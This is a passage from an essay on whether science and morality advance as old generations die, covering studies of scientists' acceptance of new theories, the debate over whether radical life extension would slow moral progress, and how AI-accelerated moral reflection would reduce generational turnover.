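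All of these studies concern theories that were eventually accepted. If old scientists ever suppressed a good theory so thoroughly that nobody took it up again, that theory would not appear in any of these samples. The studies show that communities of scientists can change their minds within a decade, but not how often they fail to.

### What a weak effect of age can mean

Economic history went through a smaller revolution when some scholars adopted cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study the past. *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (Diamond, 1980) tested whether older scholars were slower to accept it. Year of birth made a statistically significant difference but explained less than 10% of the variance in acceptance among scholars.

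That figure sounds smaller than it is. Suppose that half of a profession is older and half younger, and that 65% of the younger half accept a new method, compared with 35% of the older half. Each half is 15 points from the overall average of 50%, so

share of variance explained = 0.15² ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.09

The denominator is the variance of a yes-or-no answer that splits evenly. Age explains only 9% of that variance, even though the older and younger halves differ by 30 percentage points, because people of the same age still disagree so much. Diamond's result is therefore compatible with a substantial difference between old and young, but not with a profession divided entirely by age.

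Planck's sentence joins two events that need not have equal effects: the opponents die, and people who know the new theory take their places. Sobchuk and Beheim separate these with a method from evolutionary ecology. They think earlier research on Planck's claim reached mixed results partly because some researchers counted only the arrival of new people and others only departures. Their method splits a change in the average into three parts:

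change = effect of arrivals + effect of departures + effect of people changing

Take an invented profession of 100 scientists, 30 of whom accept a theory. Over some years 20 scientists leave, only 2 of whom accepted it, and 20 newcomers arrive, 16 of whom accept it. Of the 80 who stay, the number who accept it rises from 28 to 40. Acceptance rises from 30% to 56%, and the three parts are:

- arrivals: 20% × (80 − 30) = 10 points
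- departures: 20% × (30 − 10) = 4 points
- people changing: 80% × (50 − 35) = 12 points

In this example, deaths account for only 4 of the 26 points. Arrivals account for more because newcomers differ more from the average than the people who die do.

Sobchuk and Beheim applied the method to the topics of 23,162 works of fiction in English that 6,177 authors published between 1850 and 1940. Turnover among authors changed these topics more than changes during authors' careers did, as Underwood and colleagues found for later fiction. Authors' arrivals had almost twice the effect of their departures. Sobchuk and Beheim concluded from simulations that this difference comes from the unequal lengths of authors' careers. But theories in geology may well spread differently, because novelists have no reason to agree on what to write about and no experiment can show that a novelist chose the wrong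 topic.

### What happens to a field when its leading scientist dies

The studies of Darwin, oxygen and plate tectonics concern great revolutions. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) point out in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that revolutionary theories are very hard to resist or ignore once they exist. Resistance might matter more in ordinary science, where no single discovery settles which approach is better and scientists compete for attention. The three economists therefore asked what happens to a narrow field of research when its leading scientist dies.

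"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" starts with 12,935 elite American life scientists, roughly the top 5%, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or winning grants, at a median age of 61. Death usually removes a scientist for reasons unrelated to the state of the field. Leaders who move to a new subject may do so because their field is already changing, so comparing the fields they left would not show whether their departure caused the change.

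To define each scientist's field, they then used an algorithm from the US National Library of Medicine to find the biomedical papers most similar to each paper the scientist had published as last author in the five years before death. In the life sciences, the last author is normally the head of the laboratory. The algorithm compares the words in titles and abstracts and the subject keywords that professional indexers assign. It doesn't use citations or collaborations, so a paper by someone with no connection to the scientist counts as part of the field if it deals with the same subject.

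Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist in San Francisco who died in 2003, was the last author of 12 papers between 1998 and 2002, each of which defines one subfield. For a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, the algorithm found 72 related articles. The 452 scientists had 3,076 such subfields, most of which overlap little or not at all.

Research topics tend to grow and then decline, so just comparing a subfield before and after a scientist's death would be misleading. Azoulay and colleagues matched each subfield with subfields of eminent scientists who had not died. They looked for papers from the same journal and year as the dead scientist's paper, with a similar number of authors and citations, whose last author was a living star within five years of the dead scientist's age. Herskowitz's paper had ten such matches, including one on hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. There were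 31,142 comparison subfields in all.

Finally, they counted the papers in each subfield every year, leaving out the star's own. They counted papers with at least one of the star's former co-authors separately from papers written only by outsiders. They then measured the effect of the death by comparing the change in the star's subfields with the change in the matched ones over the same years. For example, if outsiders' papers fell from 10 a year to 8 after a death and from 10 to 7 in the comparison subfields, the death raised their output by about 14%, even though the number fell.

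Papers by the stars' former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6% (with a margin of error from about 3% to 15%), the same figure as in Azoulay and colleagues' 2015 working paper. Outsiders were already writing nearly nine tenths of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, an increase too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Only the collaborators' output fell, although Sobchuk and Beheim describe the study as showing that subfields collapsed after key scientists died.

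The two groups of subfields followed similar paths before the deaths, which supports the comparison. Afterwards the effects grew from year to year, and after five years the outsiders' gains had fully offset the collaborators' losses. The results were similar when the star died suddenly, which matters because a scientist with a long illness might arrange for a successor.

The outsiders' extra papers were unusually influential. Azoulay and colleagues ranked each paper by its later citations among all biomedical papers from the same year, and the increase in outsiders' papers was greater at each higher rank.

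| Rank by later citations | Change in papers by outsiders |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| Top quarter, below the top 5% | +13% |
| Top 5%, below the top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the lowest three ranks are too small to distinguish from zero. Citations measure how much other scientists use a paper, not whether it is right, but a surge of weak papers would have produced a different pattern.

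The new papers dealt with the subfield's main questions but drew on newer ideas, mostly from outside it. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that cited at least some of its earlier work did not increase. Even so, Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that the newcomers overturned what the field had believed, so the study does not show that the stars had been defending errors that only their deaths could remove.

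The outsiders were mostly established scientists who had previously worked on other subjects. About half of all papers in these subfields had authors with no earlier work there, but very few were by people publishing for the first time. The subfields changed because scientists moved in from neighboring areas, not because young scientists who had grown up with the new truth took over, as Planck expected.

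### What had kept outsiders away

Azoulay and colleagues found that few stars were in a position to block rivals by turning down their grant applications or rejecting their papers. In the five years before their deaths, only 3 of the 452 stars had sat on panels that judge grants for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and 3 had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think it more likely that outsiders stayed away because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure, which could happen without the star doing anything.

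They then divided the subfields at the middle of each scale and compared the outsiders' response in the two halves. Every row of the table after the first includes only the more highly cited stars.

| Characteristic | Outsiders' increase where it is low | Outsiders' increase where it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | 4% | 13% |
| Similarity of the subfield's papers to one another | 22% | 7% |
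| How closely its researchers co-operate in cliques | 14% | 7% |
| Number of star's collaborators on NIH panels | 14% | −8% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | 19% | 9% |

Outsiders moved in mainly after the deaths of the most eminent scientists. They moved in less where researchers were already a close group, or where the star's former collaborators influenced funding. The collaborators may therefore have kept protecting the field after the star's death. This evidence is weaker than the main result because many of the differences are not statistically significant, and subfields with powerful collaborators may differ in other ways that discourage newcomers.

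Most of the effect came from the stars who died youngest, and it was small and uncertain for those who died at an advanced age. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that scientists hold back their fields because age has made them rigid. But outsiders also responded most where the star's research had been losing momentum in the last years of life, so some stars may have kept a field to themselves after they had run out of new ideas for it.

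It is also unclear whether the deaths benefited science. The outsiders did not publish more in total, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. A dominant leader may help a young field agree on its methods, and the prospect of becoming one may encourage people to take risks. Azoulay and colleagues concluded in the working paper that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long", but they draw no policy conclusion in the published article. They also warn against applying their results to sciences that depend on expensive shared equipment, or in which people mostly work alone.

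### Age and trying out new ideas

Learning to use a theory is harder than accepting it, and seems to depend more on age. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, an analysis of the text of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946, found that younger researchers' papers are more likely to build on new ideas. The papers most likely to do so had a young first author and a more experienced last author. In biomedicine this usually means that a junior scientist did the research in a senior scientist's laboratory, so older scientists seem to help advance new ideas when they work with younger people.

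If scientists protected their own ideas from rivals, we would also expect reviewers to mark down original work. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, reviewers did not substantially disfavour more novel papers, and editors, especially at *Cell*, clearly preferred them. But competitions for research funding tend to select against novelty. That difference fits the evidence on NIH panels, because a scientist with a new approach needs money before producing a paper to review.

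### What carries over to morality

The philosopher William MacAskill has extended Planck's idea to morality, but the idea's record in science is a poor basis for doing so. Most British naturalists accepted evolution and most geologists accepted plate tectonics while they were still working, and age made only a modest difference to whether they did. Adults can therefore give up a central belief within a few years when the evidence is good enough.

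Geologists on both sides could agree beforehand that magnetic patterns on the sea floor were relevant to whether the crust moves. Moral disputes rarely have evidence of that kind. People who disagree about whether a wife should obey her husband, for example, have no measurement that both would accept. Some moral views do depend on facts. Research can partly answer whether small children suffer when their mothers go out to work, so an adult who opposes mothers' employment for that reason could learn that the reason is mistaken. The speed of scientific conversion suggests how fast such views could change, but it is little guide to disagreements that would remain if everyone accepted the same facts.

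Scientists also have stronger reasons than the public to accept what their colleagues accept. A geologist who rejected plate tectonics in 1975 would have had trouble publishing, teaching or understanding new research. Some of the rapid agreement may therefore have come from professional pressure as well as persuasion. The public feels social pressure on moral questions too, as the Republican retreat on same-sex marriage suggests. But most people can hold an unpopular moral view without losing their livelihood, and the pressure can change direction.

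Messeri's result on risk probably does carry over, at least to people who argue about morality in public. A young minister or academic with unorthodox moral views has more to lose by stating them than a bishop or tenured professor. New moral arguments could then come first from a society's older members, even if the young are more willing to accept them. An anonymous survey would not show this, because respondents risk nothing by answering.

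Leaders could also block new ideas where there are no experiments, since this needs only a prominent person whom others hesitate to challenge. Churches, parties and campaigning movements all have such people. A movement's members might be open to a new position for years without anybody proposing it, and their views would look settled in a panel survey. No one has tested this for morality as Azoulay and colleagues did for biology. Morality has no equivalent of a database of related papers in which to count newcomers after a leader dies.

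Planck's account also gives no reason to expect the winning view to be true. He said that the new generation is familiar with the new truth, but people can be just as familiar with a mistake. Geologists once grew up believing that continents don't move, until measurements eventually corrected them. A generation that grows up with a mistaken moral view may have nothing comparable to correct it, and the mistake would be harder to notice once the people who disagreed had died.

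## The dispute over life extension and moral progress

Planck assumed that the opponents of a new theory would eventually die. If medicine could stop ageing, most of them would live for centuries, and some scholars worry that moral change would slow as a result. *The ethics case for longevity science* (Han and de Magalhães, 2026) reports that researchers have lengthened the lives of nematode worms tenfold and of mice by half. Nobody has done anything comparable for people, but the debate is still the closest anyone has come to working out what would happen to a society that rarely gains or loses members.

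The argument for worrying has two premises:

- Moral progress depends on new generations replacing old ones.
- In a population that does not grow, much longer lives slow that replacement.

If both are true, much longer lives would slow moral progress.

### The case that long lives bring stagnation

The bioethicist Chris Gyngell (2015) argued in *The ethics of human life extension* that radically longer lives could make humanity less "evolvable", or less able to adapt, through culture as well as biology. He thought this might impede moral progress, make extinction more likely and damage institutions that promote well-being.

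He explains the moral part in an article he co-wrote for The Conversation. Long-lived people would need to have fewer children to avoid overpopulation, which would leave few young people to bring new ideas. People also tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and some people in powerful positions would have formed their moral views more than 100 years earlier. Past societies endorsed slavery and made homosexuality illegal, so present societies are probably badly wrong about something too. With slower generational turnover, they could take longer to notice.

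The political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2002), in a talk on his book *Our Posthuman Future*, made the stronger claim that people develop a world view by 25 or 30 and do not change it afterwards, and that politics therefore moves in generational steps. In a debate the following year with the science journalist Ronald Bailey, published as *What are the Possibilities and the Pitfalls in Aging Research* (2003), he called life extension a negative externality, meaning that each person has good reason to want it but it harms society.

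In *Radical Life Extension*, an analysis for an ethics centre at Santa Clara University, Green suggests that slavery and votes for women would still be unsettled political issues if people born 500 or 1,000 years ago were still alive. This is hard to test, since nobody surveyed opinion on slavery. The United States abolished slavery in 1865 while most slaveholders were still alive, but only after a civil war.

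These critics do not want to stop the research. Fukuyama said in the debate that he was not arguing for blocking anything, Gyngell's article applies the objection only to extreme life extension, and Green calls extending healthy life "something of an ethical mandate".

### What longer lives do to turnover

In a population of constant size where people live to the same age,

yearly turnover = 1 ÷ lifespan

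At a lifespan of 80 years, births and deaths each equal 1.25% of the population per year. At 800 years, each equals 0.125%. These figures include children, so they are lower than the 2% used earlier for adults. The table shows a hypothetical case in which support for some reform is 40 percentage points higher among newcomers than among the people dying, and nobody changes their mind.

| Lifespan in years | Yearly turnover | Years for support to rise by 20 points |
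|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.25% | 40 |
| 90 | 1.11% | 45 |
| 150 | 0.67% | 75 |
| 800 | 0.125% | 400 |
| 1,200 | 0.083% | 600 |

According to The Conversation, the company Retro Biosciences hopes to add ten healthy years to human life. That would slow generational replacement by only about a ninth, so the argument that longer lives would cause moral stagnation is a weak objection to current projects.

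The last row comes from a calculation by the biologist Steven Austad, which the British philosopher John Harris cites in his lecture *Intimations of Immortality* (2002). People who did not age would still die in accidents, wars and epidemics. Austad assumed that they would die at the rate of today's 11-year-olds, which gives an average life of about 1,200 years. At that rate, half of the people alive when ageing stopped would be alive about 830 years later.

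The table probably exaggerates the slowdown, because it keeps the gap at 40 points however long people live. Suppose instead that support rises by 0.5 points with each later year of birth. The people dying were born one lifespan before the people arriving, so

yearly change = (1 ÷ lifespan) × (0.5 × lifespan) = 0.5 points

If each cohort kept differing from the last, average opinion would eventually change as fast with longer lives as it does now, but it would lag much further behind the newest views. If people lived 800 years, the average person would be 400, so the average person in 2026 would have been born in 1626. Support for a single reform could not keep rising at the same pace, because the gap between old and young can never exceed 100 percentage points. With lives of 800 years, generational replacement could therefore raise support by at most 0.125 points a year.

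New cohorts might also stop differing from old ones. In a population of constant size, people under 25 make up about 31% if everyone lives to 80, but would make up only about 3% if everyone lived to 800. Young people would then meet very few people their own age, and nearly all their teachers and employers would be centuries old.

Replacement slows this much only if the population stays constant. Bailey cited a calculation by the demographer Jay Olshansky that if everyone became immortal at once and fertility followed its projected path, the world would have about 13 billion people in 2100. About 6.3 billion people were alive when Bailey spoke, so more than half of the people in 2100 would have been born after he spoke. Arrivals can change average opinion even if nobody dies, and they also had a larger effect than departures on the topics of fiction.

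The usual remedies for overpopulation would prevent new people from being born. Harris considers a tax on life extension, limits on how many children its users may have, and a scheme imagined by the biologist Tom Kirkwood in which people surrender immortality when their second child is born. Harris doubts that any of this will be urgent, because he expects that only a tiny proportion of the world's people will be able to afford the treatments for a very long time. If 10% of a population lived for 800 years and everyone else for 80, annual turnover would fall only from 1.25% to 1.14%. But the 10% would mostly be rich, and would probably have influence out of proportion to their numbers.

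### How much past change would have happened anyway

Decompositions of past trends give a rough idea of how much moral change a society would lose if people lived very long lives. The table uses the results of Morgan on race, Baunach and then Kranjac and Wagmiller on gay rights, and Cotter and colleagues on women's roles. The last column leaves the change within cohorts as it was and cuts the change from generational replacement to a tenth, as 800-year lives would.

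| Change in American opinion | Share due to replacement | Share of the change left with a tenth of the turnover |
|---|---|---|
| White opposition to policies that compensate for racial inequality, 2012–2018 | 5% | 95% |
| White prejudice and bigotry, 2012–2018 | 22% | 80% |
| Opposition to same-sex marriage, 1988–2006 | 32% | 72% |
| Acceptance of same-sex relations, 1973–2018 | 39% | 65% |
| Egalitarian views of women's roles, 1974–1994 | About 50% | About 55% |

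With less generational turnover, moral change on these questions would have been slower but would not have stopped, so the claim that progress depends on replacement is too strong. It is closer to true for premarital sex, where replacement caused most of the change. It is also more plausible over shorter periods. Between 1973 and 1991, acceptance of same-sex relations declined within cohorts, but replacement offset the decline. With a tenth of the turnover, acceptance would have fallen by about 4 points.

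The last column may be too optimistic, because some of the change within cohorts may depend on older people learning from younger people, as Mannheim thought. No decomposition can measure this, because every population researchers have surveyed was gaining young members at the ordinary rate.

Kiley and Vaisey's panel data only partly support Fukuyama's claim that people's views are fixed by 25 or 30. Lasting changes in view were rare, but on most questions they were no rarer after 30 than before. The shifts among Americans over 60 are also evidence against his claim.

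In 2002 Fukuyama also said that only Russians over 65 voted Communist, and he predicted that the party would disappear once they died. By the 2021 parliamentary election the youngest of those voters would have been 84, yet the party won about 19% of the vote by the official count. Russian elections are a poor measure of opinion, and some of these voters were probably protesting against the government, but the party had found new supporters. Fukuyama may have mistaken a difference due to age for a difference between generations, which a single election cannot establish.

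### Rulers who do not die

In *Against immortality*, an essay on a forum for people interested in effective altruism, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022) worries more about entrenched rulers than about stagnant opinion. He imagines being able to make everybody immortal at some date between 100 and 3,000 years ago, and leans against doing it. Many repressive dictators die of natural causes, and if they had not aged, one of them might have conquered the world and controlled it forever. That would be an extreme case of lock-in, a state in which a society's values become very unlikely to leave a narrow range. He would gladly raise life expectancy by 10% or 50%, but would hesitate to raise it a hundredfold before society was mature enough to handle it.

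Turnover figures are of little use in judging this danger. A ruler's death barely changes average opinion in a population of millions, but it can change a country's laws within weeks.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher who supports life extension, tried to estimate how much longer dictators would rule if they did not age. Using a database of political leaders, he modelled how the chance of losing power changes with age, then removed the effect of ageing. Authoritarian leaders, who stayed in power for about 12 years on average, would have stayed about four years longer. He found that few dictators die of natural causes in office because rivals in their own circle usually overthrow them first.

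Cotton-Barratt found this only somewhat reassuring, since he worries about the rare dictator whom nobody can remove. If 2% of ageless dictators could hold on for 1,000 years, a database of ordinary careers would hardly reveal it. But if the other 98% ruled for 16 years each, the 2% would account for more than half of all years people spent under dictators.

Defenders of life extension point out that people can be removed from ordinary positions of power before they die. Bailey mentions elections, and adds that Bill Gates founded his own company rather than working his way up at IBM. The economist Bryan Caplan makes the same point on Econlib about ageing chief executives who refuse to give younger people a chance. Sandberg suggests term limits, perhaps a rule that nobody may keep the same job for more than a century.

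These remedies would probably have helped in the biomedical fields that Azoulay and colleagues studied, where outsiders moved in after a dominant scientist died. Most of those outsiders were established researchers from other subjects, so requiring leaders to change fields might have had the same effect. But term limits change who holds office without changing what voters think. If most voters formed their moral views 300 years ago, they can elect a new president every four years and get the same policies. A new company needs only some customers, whereas a moral minority usually has to persuade a majority before it can change the law.

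### Whether old minds are rigid because they are old

Some supporters of anti-ageing research object that the stagnation argument assumes people who lived for centuries would have the minds of today's old people. They think, mostly on the basis of studies in mice, that inflammation in the ageing brain reduces curiosity, and that a treatment for ageing would restore it. People might also have more reason to re-examine their beliefs at 70 if they expected to live with the results for hundreds of years.

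The surveys suggest that bodily ageing is a minor cause of rigidity, since people are already slow to change their moral and political views in their thirties, long before most mental decline. Digital minds that never age could therefore still be rigid. The biomedical stars whose deaths did most to open their fields were the youngest, and treating ageing would let such people dominate for longer. Gyngell's article argues that confirmation bias could slow the acceptance of new theories even if scientists' brains stayed sharp.

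Very long lives might loosen people's views in another way. Harris discusses the objection that someone who lived for many centuries would become a series of different people, because the later ones would remember nothing of the earliest, though he thinks it could still be rational to want such a life. If the objection is right about memory, a woman of 700 might be no more attached to what she believed at 50 than to a distant ancestor's beliefs. A society of such people could change its views without anyone dying, but nobody knows whether convictions would fade along with the memory of how people came to hold them.

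The philosopher John K. Davis is more hopeful, and in his book *New Methuselahs* he expects that longer lives could produce a wiser, less violent and better educated society. In a review of the book, Agar is cautious about such forecasts and compares them with the confident predictions, made after European communism collapsed, that liberal democracy would spread everywhere. The same caution applies to forecasts of stagnation, since both sides are guessing how people ten times older than anyone alive would behave.

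### The cost in lives

If the world had a constant population of 8 billion, about 100 million people would die each year with lives of 80 years and about 10 million with lives of 800. Keeping lives short to speed up moral change would mean about 90 million more deaths a year. The benefit is harder to estimate. The share of egalitarian answers to one GSS question about women's roles rose by about 29 percentage points in 17 years. If half of that rise came from generational replacement, then with a tenth of the turnover the same rise would have taken about 31 years.

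Harris accepts that "fresh people, fresh ideas" matter. If turnover became too slow, he argues, a society might consider what he calls "generational cleansing", deciding how long people may reasonably live and ensuring that they died by then. He cannot see how anyone could justify killing people who want to go on living. Refusing to develop life-extending treatments is little easier to defend, because he expects longer life to come as a side effect of curing heart disease, cancer and dementia. A doctor would have to tell a 50-year-old patient that a cure exists but would let the patient live too long.

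Han and de Magalhães make a related argument that people who oppose longer lives because of overpopulation treat living people as instruments of a demographic goal. They think the interests of people who exist now should come before those of people who may never exist. The same could be said against letting people die to improve public opinion. But the victims of a moral mistake are also living people. If a society with long lives took 14 years longer to end a serious injustice, its victims, possibly many, would suffer for those 14 years. Green similarly says that stasis suits people who are content with life as it is and is bad for those in worse circumstances.

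The deaths also make room for births. MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, sees no reason to think a society is better if it divides the same amount of life among fewer people. The public may partly disagree. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey of 198 British people, in which 69% preferred a population of 2 million people living for 100 years to one of 64 million living for 75. Only 52% still chose the 2 million when the longer lives were 200 years. But respondents were choosing between imaginary worlds, which is very different from denying a cure to someone already alive.

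### Whether replacement is evidence of improvement

The stagnation argument also assumes that replacement has improved moral views. Its defenders cite slavery and the persecution of gay people, which almost everyone now agrees were wrong. But a generation's disapproval of its ancestors is weak evidence that it has learned anything. Even if moral views drifted at random, with each generation departing slightly from the last, older societies would look more mistaken the further back people looked, because older views would be further from their own. Replacement has no built-in direction, as the history of attitudes to women's roles showed.

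Changes of mind can provide better evidence of moral progress than generational replacement does. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, evenly divided over some practice, everybody hears the best case for each side. Then 100 supporters turn against the practice and 20 opponents come to support it, so opposition rises from 500 to 580. In a second town with the same initial split, 80 supporters die and 80 young opponents come of age, and opposition rises by the same amount. In the first town, five times as many people turned against the practice as came to support it, possibly because the opponents had better reasons. In the second, the supporters died without changing their minds, and the newcomers may never have considered supporting the practice. John Stuart Mill proposed a test of this kind for pleasures, in which the better of two is the one preferred by people who know both.

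The test only works if reasons caused the changes and people heard both sides. Participants in the persuasion experiments did not hear both sides. Anyone who uses the test also has to apply it when they dislike the result. Some Republicans who supported same-sex marriage in 2022 have since turned against it, so they too have held both views. Their reversal would be evidence against same-sex marriage if they had reconsidered the arguments, but much weaker evidence if they were following their party.

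Generational replacement can also spread beliefs that rest on good reasons. Fukuyama argues that black people and women gained rights largely because people discovered that human groups do not differ in the ways once used to justify excluding them. Young people can learn this at school, before they have a belief to defend or a privilege to lose, and may judge it more fairly than their parents. *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* quotes the sociologist Steve Fuller's remark that breaks with the past have often needed new generations "unburdened with the experience of their elders". But students also absorb their teachers' errors, as geologists did for decades.

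The experience that Fuller sees as a burden can also be evidence. White southerners who were adults in 1950 and still alive in 1980 had lived with both segregated and integrated schools, so they could compare the two in a way that their grandchildren could not. If people lived very long lives, many more of them could make such comparisons. However, a man who had spent 300 years under the old arrangement and 20 under the new one might prefer the old one only because he was used to it.

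## Moral reflection compressed into a few years with AI

If adults lived for 1,000 years, a society of constant size would replace only a tenth of them in a century. If AI allowed a society with ordinary lifespans to do a century of moral thinking in five years, it would also replace only about a tenth of its adults in that time. Some philosophers think AI could put humanity in roughly this position. They had earlier proposed the opposite, a period of moral reflection lasting thousands of years.

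### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a proposal for a period he calls the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters. In a passage that *For A Deep Reflection* quotes, Ord writes that people could then take their time to work out what they truly want from the future.

MacAskill had sketched the idea in two 2018 interviews, which *Quotes about the long reflection* reproduces. In one he imagined 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, and in the other he suggested perhaps a million years. Even Aristotle, who devoted his life to such questions, thought slavery was justified, so MacAskill expects that people today are making equally serious mistakes. If humanity could last for billions of years, 10,000 years of thought would take up very little of its future.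 During the reflection, people would avoid irreversible steps, such as settling other star systems, and commit only to things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as greater knowledge and empathy.

At a turnover of 2% a year, the whole adult population would turn over 200 times in 10,000 years. The long reflection would therefore involve a great deal of generational replacement, although MacAskill described it as a research project. This assumes that people would still die at the usual ages, which is doubtful given the advanced technology he had in mind.

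Ord has since explained his view in a reply to Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, objects that the phrase "long reflection" implies that people only lack time to think. He believes they are also bad at philosophy, unaware of how bad they are, easy to manipulate and strongly motivated by status. Ord largely agreed, and said people would have to improve these abilities during the reflection. He sees it as a continuation of the messy process by which philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved moral views over three thousand years. He thinks it would ideally last thousands of years and come before anyone built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Everyone who contributed to the earlier progress eventually died and left it to others, so a reflection without generational turnover would not quite continue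 the same process.

The proposal has critics even among people who share its aims. *Long reflection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, reports the objection that making humanity safe would itself require the irreversible decisions that the reflection is supposed to inform, such as those on global government and space settlement. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, quotes Cotton-Barratt's doubt that the reflection would be a distinct phase, since people may have to keep reflecting as new questions arise.

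### A century of progress in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025) explains why humanity may not get thousands of years for moral reflection. It estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If recent trends continued, AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year, because models become about ten times cheaper to run each year while the hardware for running them grows 2.5-fold. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small share of it. But if AI and human effort were equal at the start of a year, the total would be about 13 times as large by the end. The paper concludes that a century's worth of technological progress would probably follow in less than ten years.

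To show what that would be like, they imagine the events of 1925–2025 happening ten times as fast. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. But people would not think or learn any faster, and many institutions run on fixed schedules. They suggest that a fairer comparison is a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

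MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring the fastest progress where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in mathematics, and slower progress where researchers depend on lengthy experiments, as in drug development. Moral philosophy requires no laboratory, so AI could probably produce arguments about ethics very quickly, but it could not speed up the experience of living under a new law or raising a child in a new kind of family.

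New technology would also raise moral questions that could not wait for the next generation. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the examples of what rights digital beings should have and who should own resources in space. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at more than one in three. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly speeds up research, including research on AI itself. His figure is a personal judgement, and the argument for it depends on trends continuing until AI does as much research as people.

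### How few people would be replaced

The formula for the speed of replacement also applies to a compressed reflection, in which AI fits decades or centuries of moral deliberation into months or years. The table assumes that 2% of adults are new each year, that support for a reform is 40 points higher among new adults than among those who die, and that nobody changes their mind.

| Length of the reflection | Adults replaced | Rise in support from replacement |
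|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 0.8 points |
| 5 years | 10% | 4 points |
| 10 years | 20% | 8 points |
| 50 years | All | 40 points |

Even if every new adult supported the reform and everyone who died opposed it, five years of replacement would raise support by only 10 points.

The share of American adults who rejected the male-breadwinner ideal rose by 29 percentage points between 1977 and 1994, and generational replacement accounted for about half of the rise. If the same change took a tenth of the time, or 1.7 years, replacement would contribute about 1.5 points. Change within cohorts would have to contribute the other 27.5, nearly twice as much as it did between 1977 and 1994.

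Even people who turned 18 during a five-year reflection would have been at least 13 when it began, and no adult could have grown up entirely under the new conditions until 18 years had passed. If Mannheim was right about early impressions, nearly all the participants would judge those conditions by standards they had formed before the reflection began.

Adults can change their minds within a few years, as most geologists did about plate tectonics, but in Kiley and Vaisey's four-year panels, very few people changed their views for good on most questions. AI can change opinions within minutes, though in the one experiment on political issues that included a follow-up, most of the effect had faded within a month.

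### What a short reflection would lose

The most obvious loss from compressing moral reflection into a few years is the judgement of people who formed their views under the new conditions. If a society had to decide within five years whether digital minds may own property or vote, nobody taking part would have grown up with such minds. People who later did might find it natural to treat them as persons, or might learn from long acquaintance that they only imitate feelings. They could still be wrong, but they would have evidence that no adult could have had at the time of the decision.

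Most people in power would also keep their positions during a short reflection. Very few leaders would die in five years, so outsiders would rarely get the kind of opening that deaths created in biomedical research. Politicians lose office more often, but founders of movements, heads of churches and owners of companies may stay for decades.

The loss would be greatest on questions that adults seldom reconsider but on which generations differ. The share of Americans who disapprove of premarital sex would fall by only about 2.6 percentage points in five years at the pace of the past half-century. A short reflection would lose little on abortion, because the generations give similar answers.

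People would also have less time to find out whether a change of opinion was temporary. Americans who ended their reflection in 2000 might have mistaken the temporary decline in support for women's equality for a considered judgement, and those who ended it today could not know whether the fall in support for same-sex marriage will last. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that institutions, which usually learn by trial and error over human lifetimes, would be too slow in an intelligence explosion. Some evidence takes a generation to arrive. For example, people may not know whether a new way of bringing up children is harmful until the children are adults.

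### What it would gain

In a reflection that lasted 10,000 years, each generation would have to learn the earlier arguments, and would probably lose some of them. If it lasted five years, 90% of the adults who were there at the start would still be there at the end. They could remember which predictions had failed, which compromises people had tried, and who had argued for the opposite position a year before. Mannheim thought forgetting is useful to a society, but a society that forgets an argument may also repeat the mistake that the argument exposed.

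If AI produced a century's worth of arguments in five years, even a person who did nothing but read could follow only a small part of them. Participants might therefore remember little of what had persuaded others.

The reasons for a change would also be easier to trace. Replacement can account for at most 10 points of any shift in five years, so the rest of a larger shift must have happened among people whom researchers can still question. If researchers interviewed the same people every six months for five years, they would have eleven answers from each, while Kiley and Vaisey had three. They could then tell lasting changes from passing ones much more reliably. With the participants' permission, they could keep records of conversations with AI systems, check which arguments came before a change of view, and see whether people who had heard both sides mostly moved one way and stayed there.

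If moral reflection took only a few years, most of the people who reached its conclusions would live with them, many for decades. In a 10,000-year reflection, 199 of the 200 successive adult populations would die before it ended. People who expect to live under a rule have a reason to think carefully about it, though they may also favour rules that suit themselves. The advantage of deciding quickly shrinks the longer the decision lasts. If it could not be reversed for 1,000 years, about 20 adult populations would live under it and only the first would have had any say.

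### Undying minds and minds made to order

MacAskill's fullest account of how moral change might end is *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought. It answers the objection that no attempt to improve the distant future can have a lasting effect because history is always in flux. MacAskill attributes this flux to three limits on people with power: they die, they cannot fix the values of the next generation, and they cannot build institutions that reliably pursue their aims after they are gone. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can, might remove all three limits within decades.

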